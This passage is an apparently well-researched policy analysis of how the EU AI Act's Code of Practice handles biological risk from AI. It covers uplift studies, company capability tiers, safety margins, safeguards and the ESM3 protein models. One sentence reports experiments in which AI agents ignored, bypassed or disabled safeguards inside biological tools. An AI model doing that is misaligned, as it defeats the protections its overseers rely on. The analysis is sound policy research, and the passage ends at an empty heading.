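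Benchmarks are much cheaper than trials that observe people at work, so it matters whether their results agree. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, run from June to August 2025. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The groups had similar previous experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 points on a 30-point scale. They attempted laboratory tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from genetic material. The researchers fixed their analysis in advance and did not know which group each participant was in.

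The main measure was completion of the workflow, which 5.2% of the model group (about four people) and 6.6% of the internet group (about five people) managed. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%), but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis and estimated that a model multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). People with a model also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

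This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 had no dramatic effect on beginners, but much weaker evidence that they had no effect at all. So few people finished the workflow that the trial could hardly have detected a modest improvement in completion, and the pooled range includes both a reduction in success and a more than twofold increase. The trial also didn't cover experts, who might use a model quite differently.

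Beginners gained far more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), also from February, compared novices using ordinary internet access with novices who also had models, on written questions and coding tasks. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. The study's description of assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87) is based on a ratio of odds. On one coding task, the average score was 0.778 with a model and 0.167 without. The assisted group scored slightly lower only on a set of long virology answers, at 0.534 against 0.582.

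A provider would report large uplift if it relied on the computer tasks, but little or none if it relied on the laboratory trial. The Code's demand for external validity favours the laboratory trial, since an attacker eventually has to make something. But laboratory trials are slow. This one took a summer to run and was published the following February, by which time developers had released newer models. Its result can't rule out uplift from the considerably more capable models of late 2026, and a user more practised with chatbots might have done better even with the old ones. The computer-based study suggests that extra capability would show first in design and planning, but only a new trial could establish how much of it now carries over to laboratory work.

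Measure 7.6 partly allows for this delay. A signatory must update its assessment when new research materially undermines its tests. In most cases it must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models every six months. A provider that had relied on benchmarks would have good reason to reconsider its assessment after the February trial. Each new model would be a good reason to reconsider an assessment that relied on the trial.

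### Outside evaluators, and when a provider can do without them

Appendix 3.5 requires qualified independent evaluators, as well as the provider's own staff, to test the model. The evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider, though the provider selects them and explains its choice. If the provider searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds nobody suitable, it may proceed without them. It must then count the missing evidence as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

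After release, Measure 3.5 requires the provider to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider may normally delay their publications by no more than 30 business days, but may delay them longer in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. A finding about how to extract dangerous biological information from the model might well qualify. The amount of outside testing still varies between companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its range of outside testers.

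Appendix 2 waives both duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. Each risk is compared separately, so a model might qualify for biology but not for cyberattacks. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant light benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The provider must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no difference in design or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

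The exemption sensibly saves a company from repeating expensive work for every small variant, but its weak point is the reference model. Any model on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as one without having gone through the Code's procedure, if the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The provider may also disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. Appendix 2 does not stop a similarly safe model from later becoming a reference itself, so a series of minor gains could add up to a large one. The appendix requires a wide safety margin for uncertainty in the comparison, but the provider decides how wide.

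### The tiers now in force

Measure 4.1 requires a provider to say how much capability is too much. For some systemic risks it can use other criteria, but for biology it must define tiers by what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The provider must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far.

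Three companies have published tiers detailed enough to compare. OpenAI's summary dates from May 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is effective from 8 July and is the latest version according to *Published company policies* by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April.

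| Tier | Whom the model helps | With what | How much | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful" help that enables them to do it | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Tier 3 | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone with connected equipment | A highly dangerous novel threat; working alone, a regulated or novel one | Enables the expert, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle | Not stated |
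| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons with catastrophic potential | "Significantly" helps | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team that includes recent PhDs | Designing and deploying new weapons that could do harm on the scale of COVID-19 | Replaces one of a few hundred leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
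| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | CBRN attacks causing significant but not severe harm | Uplift that creates a "material risk" | No generative AI |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | CBRN scenarios | Uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |

All three companies have at least one tier that compares a model with a fixed point in the past, so the baseline does not rise as chatbots improve. In those tiers, a model does not count as safer just because last year's chatbot was nearly as good, which is stricter than anything in the Code.

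The companies differ more over who the model helps. A trained virologist reproducing a known threat fell between the early thresholds and is still hard to place. OpenAI's lowest tier includes a model that "lowers barriers to experts", so helping the virologist would not move a model above that tier. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns people with basic training, and its threshold for new ones concerns work that now requires a world-leading specialist. Google DeepMind had separate thresholds for novices and experts in 2024 but now sorts attackers by resources, so a virologist with a small budget could count, though the framework doesn't define what budget is "low to medium".

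OpenAI's description of CBRN risk repeats the Code's clause almost word for word, including the reference to accidents. But its tiers describe only the creation of threats, and those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind concern weapons and attacks, so none of the six tiers in the table covers accidents. OpenAI's Tier 2 uses the same wording as the "high" biological threshold in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which came out three months before the Code, so the Code changed very little about the company's actual threshold.

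These tiers are also only loosely "measurable", because none contains a number for uplift. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its policy is voluntary, and the company handles legal duties that go further in separate documents, such as its compliance framework for California's law, so the AI Office may have more exact tiers than the public does. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new tracked levels but criticises the company's reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability. If a Gemini model reached the critical level, Google DeepMind would have to write a new tier, because version 3.1 has no higher one for CBRN.

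Companies can start from an example framework, with sample wording and blanks to fill in, that METR (2025) based mainly on the Code's safety chapter. METR warns that it doesn't believe the example reduces risks to acceptable levels.

Mistral, the leading European developer, has also signed the Code. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed it among the companies that had joined an earlier set of international safety commitments but not yet published a framework. The Future of Life Institute gave it a failing grade for safety in July 2026 and ranked it last. Under the Code, signatories must give the AI Office their full framework within five business days of approving it, but they have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The lack of a public framework is therefore not in itself a breach, but it prevents outsiders from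 comparing Mistral's biological tier with those of other developers.

### The safety margin

Measure 4.1 requires a provider to include a safety margin when it compares its test result with the tier. The margin must allow for later gains in capability, tests that failed to draw out everything the model can do, and safeguards that users might get around. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but does not specify its size.

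Companies have used the margin to act before they are sure. OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out, even without direct evidence. It applied this reasoning to cyberattacks in 2026, when it concluded overnight that it could not rule out critical capability in a new model. Anthropic had decided on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them, partly to gain practice. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. These are all reasonable ways to satisfy the Code, but one company's standard can't be converted into another's. Whether a company can rule out a capability depends on how much doubt its experts will tolerate, which outsiders can't easily check.

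### One result under two tiers

An invented example shows how much the tier matters. Suppose a provider recruits 300 beginners for a harmless substitute task. Of the 150 who have only the internet, 30 (20%) succeed, compared with 48 (32%) of the 150 who also have the model. The uplift is 12 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 2 to 22 points. The 95% range for the success rate with the model is about 25% to 39%.

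Company A's tier covers models that *enable* beginners, which it measures as a success rate of at least 50% with the model. Company B's tier covers models that *significantly help* beginners, which it measures as an uplift of at least 15 points. As a safety margin, both take the upper end of the range and add 5 points, in case the testers missed some of the model's ability.

For Company A, 39% plus 5 points is 44%, which is below 50%, so its model has not reached the tier. For Company B, 22 points plus 5 is 27, well above 15, so its model has reached the tier. Company A can release its model with its ordinary safeguards, while Company B has to add stronger ones or hold its model back. Company B's result depends on the margin, because the central estimate of 12 points is below 15.

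Both tiers concern capability and can be measured. Each company would also have to justify its number to the AI Office, which might find 50% too lenient, though the Code doesn't state that it is. The two approaches resemble wording already in use. OpenAI's Tier 2 refers to help that "enables" beginners, and Anthropic's refers to AI that can "significantly help" them. Neither company has published numbers like these.

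The choice of task can matter as much as the choice of tier. Calculated roughly from the percentages in the February 2026 trial, the upper end of the uplift range is about 6 points for the workflow and 29 points for cell culture. After adding its 5 points, Company B would find that the models had reached its tier on cell culture but not on the workflow, although both results came from the same people in the same summer.

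### Deciding whether to go ahead

Under Measure 4.2, the firmest part of the procedure, a signatory may develop, sell or use the model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. Reaching a risk tier therefore doesn't necessarily rule out using a model. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can still deploy a model with "high" capability once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, while "critical" capability requires safeguards during development as well.

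Google DeepMind measures uplift against a world without generative AI, but when it judges the remaining risk, it may consider what other public models can do. It reasons that if a rival offers similar capability with few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. That is true of any single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them, and measuring against a world without generative AI loses much of its value.

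In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. In the 2026 versions, it separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if a careful developer pauses, careless ones may continue without it. Measure 4.2 has no exception for competition. But it binds only signatories, and each signatory writes its own criteria for "acceptable", so the AI Office will have to decide whether a rival's weak safeguards justify accepting more risk.

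### Safeguards

Measure 5.1 requires appropriate safeguards that withstand attempts to defeat them, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and retraining of the model. The Code's examples, none of which is compulsory, include filtering the training data, screening users' prompts and the model's answers, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users.

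The level 3 protections that Anthropic has promised to maintain or improve for non-novel weapons combine several safeguards. Separate AI models, called classifiers, check questions and answers as they pass and block dangerous exchanges. Trusted users can obtain exemptions. The company also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks and watches for signs of organised misuse. In an earlier plan, Anthropic (2026) described vetting partners on whether they were trustworthy and how beneficial their intended use was. Under the second criterion, a company applies the old purpose test to a customer.

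For a vaccine researcher, the provider's access policy may matter more than its tier. The Code permits one company to refuse her question and another to answer it after verifying her employer, even if both agree that a model is dangerous in the hands of beginners.

A provider's release strategy limits which safeguards it can use. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer screen conversations or check accounts, and users can retrain it to remove refusals. Data filtering may still help, as may delaying public download, which the Code also lists. Appendix 3.3 requires the provider to test whether its safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely they are to weaken. The more the release decision depends on the safeguards, the more testing they need. Company B in the example would therefore have to test its filters thoroughly, while Company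 A, having found the model below its tier, would need to do less testing.

### The Model Report and its list of refusals

The provider sets all this out in a Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, it must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe its safety margins, and identify the conditions under which this justification would fail. Measure 7.3 requires the results of all relevant evaluations, an account of how the provider ran and scored them, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards. The provider must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can examine some answers itself.

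Measure 7.1 requires the report to specify how the provider intends the model to behave, "listing topics on which the model is intended to refuse instructions". This requirement comes closer to defining hazardous biology than anything in the clause on CBRN, because a provider has to write down some of its limits on biological topics to comply.

The Code doesn't prescribe the topics or how narrowly to define them. One provider might write "biological weapons" and leave the rest to its classifiers, and another might name particular techniques for making a pathogen more dangerous. A list of topics is also an imperfect record of what a model does, because models sometimes refuse harmless questions and answer dangerous ones. Still, the list gives the AI Office a statement of what an ordinary user should be unable to get, which a capability tier doesn't.

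The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. A provider acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it first sends an interim version. The provider may redact only what national security law requires, though in biology that could cover some of the most informative results. Everyone else gets at most a summary, which may leave out commercial secrets and anything that would make the provider's safeguards easier to defeat.

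## July 2025 to 2026: specialised biology models that may fall outside

The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and some of the most capable AI models in biology may not count as general-purpose. Scientists train these models mainly on data such as protein or DNA sequences, and use them to predict how a protein folds or to design a new one. Such a model could help someone make a weapon without explaining anything in words. Whether its provider must assess that risk depends largely on how much computing went into it and what kind of output it produces.

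### Two thresholds and designation

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. It gives no way to measure these properties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published eight days after the Code, set a test in paragraph 17. A model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

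That amount of computing is typical for training a model with a billion parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) on a large dataset. The Commission first proposed 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts. It raised the number because several of its example models below 10²³ came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it considered those models unrepresentative of the ones the Act should cover.

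Above 10²³ operations, providers mostly have to produce documents, such as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The duty to assess and mitigate biological risk starts at the second threshold, 10²⁵ operations. Above that, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model matches the most advanced ones and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception.

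The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, and the type of inputs and outputs, with biological sequences as the example. Legislators clearly had biology in mind, but the annex only helps the Commission choose among models that are already general-purpose. The example could refer to a chatbot that also processes DNA sequences rather than a model that processes only DNA.

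### ESM3 against the thresholds

ESM3 is a family of protein models from EvolutionaryScale, an American company. The models work with a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and function. A user enters what is known, such as part of a sequence and some keywords about function, and the model fills in the rest. The three sizes have 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download an open version of the smallest, but the other two are available only through the company's online service, which has safety filters.

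*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) uses the ESM3 family to test how far the Act extends. It attributes training compute of 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to the smallest version, whereas *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (2025), by Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, attributes 10²⁴ to the largest.

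A rough calculation supports Hopkins. A common estimate is that training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, or unit of data, processed. Qureshi and colleagues report 771 billion tokens of training data. A total of 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations would allow a plausible 2.4 or so passes through that data at 98 billion parameters, but about 165 passes at 1.4 billion, which is implausible.

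The largest ESM3 was therefore trained with about eleven times the compute of the first threshold and about a ninth of the second. If the company trained the smallest version on the same data for the same number of passes, it used only about 1.5 × 10²² operations. That version, which anyone can download and on which Qureshi and colleagues base their case, would then fail the Commission's test on compute as well as on language.

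| Route into the Act | Test | Main consequence | Largest ESM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicative test (paragraph 17) | More than 10²³ operations, and generates language, or images or video from text | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary | Passes on compute; fails on output if "language" means human language |
| Exception (paragraph 20) | Significant generality and a wide range of tasks, despite failing the indicative test | The same | Open to argument |
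| Presumption of systemic risk | General-purpose, with more than 10²⁵ operations | Duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks | Below the threshold |
| Designation (Annex XIII) | General-purpose, with capabilities or impact equivalent to the most advanced models | The same duty | Possible only if it is general-purpose |

### How much ESM3 might help an attacker

Qureshi and colleagues map ESM3 onto seven steps that an attacker would have to complete, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon.

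Modest help at several steps can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success, because the attacker has to succeed at all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 50% chance at each of seven independent steps, and so about a 0.8% chance of completing the chain. Raising the chance to 60% at four of the steps roughly doubles the chance of completing it, to 1.6%. The authors make this argument in reply to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin and colleagues, 2024), a sceptical paper that they read as holding that a biological tool matters in the real world only if it transforms the chain by itself.

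The multiplication is sound, but nobody has measured its inputs. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and rest on ESM3's documentation, and that the chain combines obtaining materials, getting into a laboratory and avoiding detection into a single step. If that step is nearly impossible for most people, so is the whole attack, however good the design. Their analysis is weak evidence for restricting ESM3 but a better reason to make the provider test it, which would be the first step in the Code's procedure.

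### Whether a protein sequence is language

ESM3 could count as a general-purpose model under the Act. Recital 98 suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision, should count as having significant generality, and even the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters. However, Recital 99 gives models that produce text, audio, images or video as typical examples. Neither recital makes clear whether designing proteins, predicting their structures and labelling their functions are many distinct tasks or variations on one.

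Hopkins argues that the AI Office could settle the matter by confirming that "language" in paragraph 17 includes the language of proteins, in which combinations of amino acids carry meaning as words do. The Commission's science service used a similar phrase in the title of an August 2026 article, *Biological AI models: new paradigms to leverage the languages of life*. But according to paragraph 19, the Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because no other kind of output confers such a wide range of capabilities. A footnote extends "text" to computer code but doesn't mention biological sequences. Although Qureshi and colleagues would like ESM3 to be covered, they conclude that the Commission meant human language.

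Hopkins's second route, through paragraph 20, is more promising. It allows a model that fails the indicative test to qualify "exceptionally" if it is general enough. Hopkins points out that ESM3 works across sequence, structure and function, and that other biological models can take its output as their input, which widens what it can do. However, the Commission's examples of models outside the scope include one trained with 10²⁴ operations specifically to model weather or physical systems. The Commission excludes that model because it performs only a narrow set of tasks, so the example doesn't settle whether ESM3 qualifies. It does suggest that the Commission won't readily treat breadth within one science as generality.

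Under either route, the provider of the largest ESM3 would have to document the model and summarise its training data, but would have no duty to assess biological risk until the Commission also designated the model.

### Aims and scope

Hopkins argues more broadly that the guidelines contradict the aims of both the Act and the Code. The Code's CBRN clause covers two dangers, lower barriers for attackers and more harmful attacks. She associates the first mainly with chatbots and the second with biological models, which might one day help make a pathogen deadlier or more transmissible. On her reading, the Commission has left out the models most relevant to the second danger.

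Legally, "contradict" is too strong. The Act ties systemic risk to general-purpose models, so legislators had excluded narrow ones before the Commission wrote any guidelines. The Commission then chose a test of generality that biological models would almost always fail. Her complaint is stronger as a policy argument, since the harm the clause describes is the same whichever kind of model contributes to it.

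Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which the EU could combine:

- The Commission could read "generality" broadly enough to include ESM3, then designate it under Annex XIII.
- It could revise the guidelines by dropping the language requirement, making an exception to it, or recognising generality within a specialised field.
- Legislators could amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a model whether or not it is general-purpose.
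- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls or the proposed Biotech Act.

They consider designation the easiest short-term remedy and would combine it with new guidelines. Designation is quick, but the Commission would have to show that a protein model is equivalent to the most advanced general-purpose models. Under the guidelines that level rises over time, and ESM3 dates from 2024. Revising the guidelines needs no legislation, but dropping the language requirement might not cover every version of ESM3. It would bring in the largest, which already has safety filters, but leave out the smallest, which anyone can run at home, if that version's training compute is below 10²³ FLOP.

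Export controls have a similar weakness, because their public-domain exemption would probably cover a model that is already free to download. Amending Article 51 is slow but addresses the actual obstacle. It also fits Halstead's view in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that these tools may be more dangerous than chatbots and will probably need their own policy.

The United States briefly had a rule of this kind. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, a thousandth of the general one, as NTI's *Risky Business* describes. The threshold of 10²³ operations would have covered the largest ESM3 model without any argument about language. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

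### Expert users, research and agents

One reply to Hopkins is that few people can use these models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, says in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that users often have to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, write their own scripts and interpret technical results. This answers fears about beginners well, but not fears about experts, the main concern of the "potential impact" half of the clause.

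The expertise needed to use specialised biology models is also becoming less of a barrier for beginners. The brief cites a June 2026 assessment by the research institute RAND, which found that AI agents based on language models could already perform initial tasks in selecting and operating biological tools. An agent can lower the barrier by doing work that used to require training, even if it doesn't advance biology.

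A second objection is that wider rules would burden useful research. Hopkins replies that only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties and that the Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. Her reply is stronger for universities than for companies, since she notes that the exemption wouldn't cover a commercial model such as the largest ESM3.

Providers would also struggle to know what a good assessment looks like. *Artificial Intelligence for Biology* (Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues, 2026), a study of 480 biological AI systems by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that frameworks for judging misuse potential are still under development. The Code expects state-of-the-art tests, but this field may have few established methods for providers to follow.

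Developers have not filled the gap voluntarily. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found documented safeguards for 95% of frontier language models in its database, but for only 1.4% of other biological models. Many models in the second group probably need none, because a program that sorts cell types, for example, is of little use to an attacker. The 1.4% figure is therefore a poor measure of danger, but it suggests that few developers would adopt safeguards without a rule.

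A third reply is that regulators can manage much of the risk through the general-purpose models that operate the tools. The Frontier Model Forum recommends evaluating models and tools together, because the combination may have abilities that neither has alone. It also reports experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards inside a biological tool, so rules for toolmakers would not be enough either. A signatory could include ESM3 in its CBRN scenarios and test whether its agent helps a novice use that tool.

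The Code already requires tests that match realistic misuse, but practice is uneven. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that evaluations have concentrated on standard public releases and covered trusted-access programmes less consistently. Biologists are most likely to use a model with fewer restrictions through those programmes. Chatbot tests also don't cover an expert who runs ESM3 without a chatbot.

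### The guidelines since July 2025

The Commission does not appear to have revised its test or clarified how it applies to biological models. In April 2026 its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page still showed the original text. At the end of July, *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, still gave the current criterion as 10²³ operations and the same kinds of output. It dates the guidelines to 2026, which could suggest a new version, but the Commission's publication page dates them to 18 July 2025.

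Legislators amended the Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The changes that Mayer Brown lists cover subjects such as deadlines for high-risk systems, machinery and a ban on "nudifier" apps, and none of them removes the requirement that a model be general to be designated. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until it does, the Commission will enforce the Act according to its own interpretation.

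On that reading, the Code defines a hazard only when it comes from a certain kind of model. Suppose a trained biologist wants to redesign a toxin. If a chatbot trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could give significant help, its provider must assess the systemic risk and keep it acceptable. EvolutionaryScale would have no such duty for ESM3, even if ESM3 could give the same or better help and the two companies agreed completely about which biology is dangerous. As agents take over the running of biological tools, more of this work will pass through models that the Code covers, but the experts best able to increase the harm of an attack need agents least.

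## August 2025 to 2026: whether companies apply the same line to users everywhere

The Code can affect users outside Europe only if a model's developer accepts it, or has to satisfy the AI Act in some other way, and then gives those users the same version that Europeans get. Developers appear to apply the same limits on biology nearly everywhere, but it is much less clear that the Code is the reason, because some of the most important safeguards existed before the duties they now help to meet.

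### Who has signed

Twenty-six companies had signed by 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21. The smaller companies listed had changed somewhat. Accexible, for example, was listed in April but not in September. The large developers that signed at the start, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, were all still listed.

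Elon Musk's company xAI appears separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers biological risk. It has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

The list doesn't show which chapters each of the 21 signed. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Safety and Security chapter is optional for providers that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk. A signature from Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, is therefore little evidence of a commitment on biology. The chapter's influence depends on a few companies with very large models: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and probably Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral.

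Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. Meta had its own safety policy, the Frontier AI Framework, which covers chemical and biological risks. Version 1.1 is dated 14 July 2025, four days before Kaplan's announcement. De Biase (2026) reported in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* that Meta accepted a different European code, on labelling AI-generated content, in the summer of 2026.

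DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and other major Chinese developers are not on the list. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) and *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), both from November 2025, compare the Code's measures with the published frameworks of eight companies. They give a dated framework for each of the five American companies and none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The Act still applies to a Chinese model on the EU market if it is large enough. But these companies have published many of their models for anyone to download, so their choices affect users well beyond China.

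Signing the Code and publishing a safety policy are only loosely related. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025. Seven of them are signatories, counting xAI, and five are not: G42, Magic, Meta, Naver and NVIDIA. Mistral signed the Code but had no published policy. A reader interested in how a company handles biological risk would have learned more from its own policy than from the Commission's list of signatories.

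### What companies were already doing

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling et al., 2025), a study associated with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the safety and security commitments in the Code's third draft with what companies had already said in public. For each measure, Stelling and colleagues looked for relevant passages in safety frameworks, model documentation and similar material from more than a dozen companies. For most measures, they found passages from at least five companies.

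This is good evidence that the draft mostly described things the industry had at least promised to do. It doesn't show compliance, since a company can write a policy without following it, and Stelling and colleagues don't claim that it does. A relevant passage may also be vaguer than the measure it is paired with, and a measure with precedents at five companies could still require something new from all the others.

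In biology, the precedents for the Code included working safeguards as well as policy documents. Anthropic turned on its level 3 safeguards, including its classifiers, in May 2025, about seven weeks before the Code's final text. According to Anthropic, it built the classifiers to comply with its voluntary policy, and some other companies have since added similar ones. OpenAI followed on 17 July, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the product as having reached its "high" biological level. One automated monitor picked out conversations about biology, and a second checked whether the answers were dangerous.

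Both companies wrote their first biological thresholds in 2023, before anyone began drafting the Code, so the expectation of new rules explains little about the substance of what they did. It may have affected the timing, because the first draft of the Code came out in November 2024 and a company that expected a duty in August had good reason to prepare in May.

The companies say they influenced the EU, rather than the reverse. When Anthropic announced that it intended to sign the Code, it wrote that the frameworks the Code requires "build upon" its own policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic did, and these became a foundation for regulation. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but the drafting history supports it.

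| Date | Company | Step | State of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Second version of the Preparedness Framework | Third draft public |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Level 3 safeguards in use | Third draft public |
| 14 July 2025 | Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | Final text four days old |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI | "High" biological safeguards for ChatGPT agent | Final text a week old |
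| 20 August 2025 | xAI | Risk Management Framework | Duties in force |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Duties in force |
| December 2025 | Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | Duties in force |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Duties in force |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | Duties in force |

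### What changed once the duties applied

The clearest change that a company attributes to the Code is the last one in the table. OpenAI (2026) introduced its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the Code and with California's law, and wrote that the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. In July 2026, two days before the Act's rules on models became enforceable, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) went a little further and described how the company had "strengthened" its approach in line with the EU framework. OpenAI said it had followed most of the practices listed there for years, including testing before release and bringing in outside experts.

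Some of the new provisions in the Frontier Governance Framework apply only to Europe. OpenAI names its Irish subsidiary as the provider of its models in the EU and has that company's board oversee systemic risk there. It also promises to keep safety reports up to date only for models subject to the EU Act. The biological tiers have no such limit. OpenAI uses the same tiers, and so the same threshold, for California and the EU.

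The Code's influence is easier to see in harmful manipulation, a risk that companies had been neglecting. It includes using a model to distort people's beliefs on a large scale, and is another of the four risks that every signatory must assess. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. A year later, it brought manipulation back in its Frontier Governance Framework, noting that it was still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk. Google DeepMind added an exploratory threshold for manipulation in September 2025, seven weeks after the duties took effect.

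There was no comparable jump for biology. OpenAI kept its threshold for helping novices. Google DeepMind did add its lower, "tracked" CBRN level in April 2026, and the Code may have encouraged this. But Google DeepMind's list of the work that informed its framework cites the British government, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum, and not the Code. The contrast between biology and manipulation is what we would expect if the Code mainly changed behaviour where companies had no settled practice. The pattern comes from only a few firms, though, and Anthropic is an exception, since the announcement of its compliance framework listed cyberattacks, CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control but not manipulation.

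*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate documents for their legal duties, while Google DeepMind appears to have kept a single framework. Separate documents are a drawback for anyone hoping that the Code will raise standards, because they let a company limit its legal commitments to what the law requires and change its voluntary ones whenever it likes.

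The Code could still make it harder for companies to drop their safety commitments. Anthropic made this argument about California's law, writing that a legal requirement prevents companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improve or competition intensifies. Such a requirement could be important, because Anthropic itself dropped its unconditional promise on acceptable risk in February 2026, though it kept its biological safeguards. Outsiders can't tell whether the Code had any part in its keeping them. A real test would require a signatory that wanted to drop a biological safeguard and found that it couldn't.

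### A forecast from 2022

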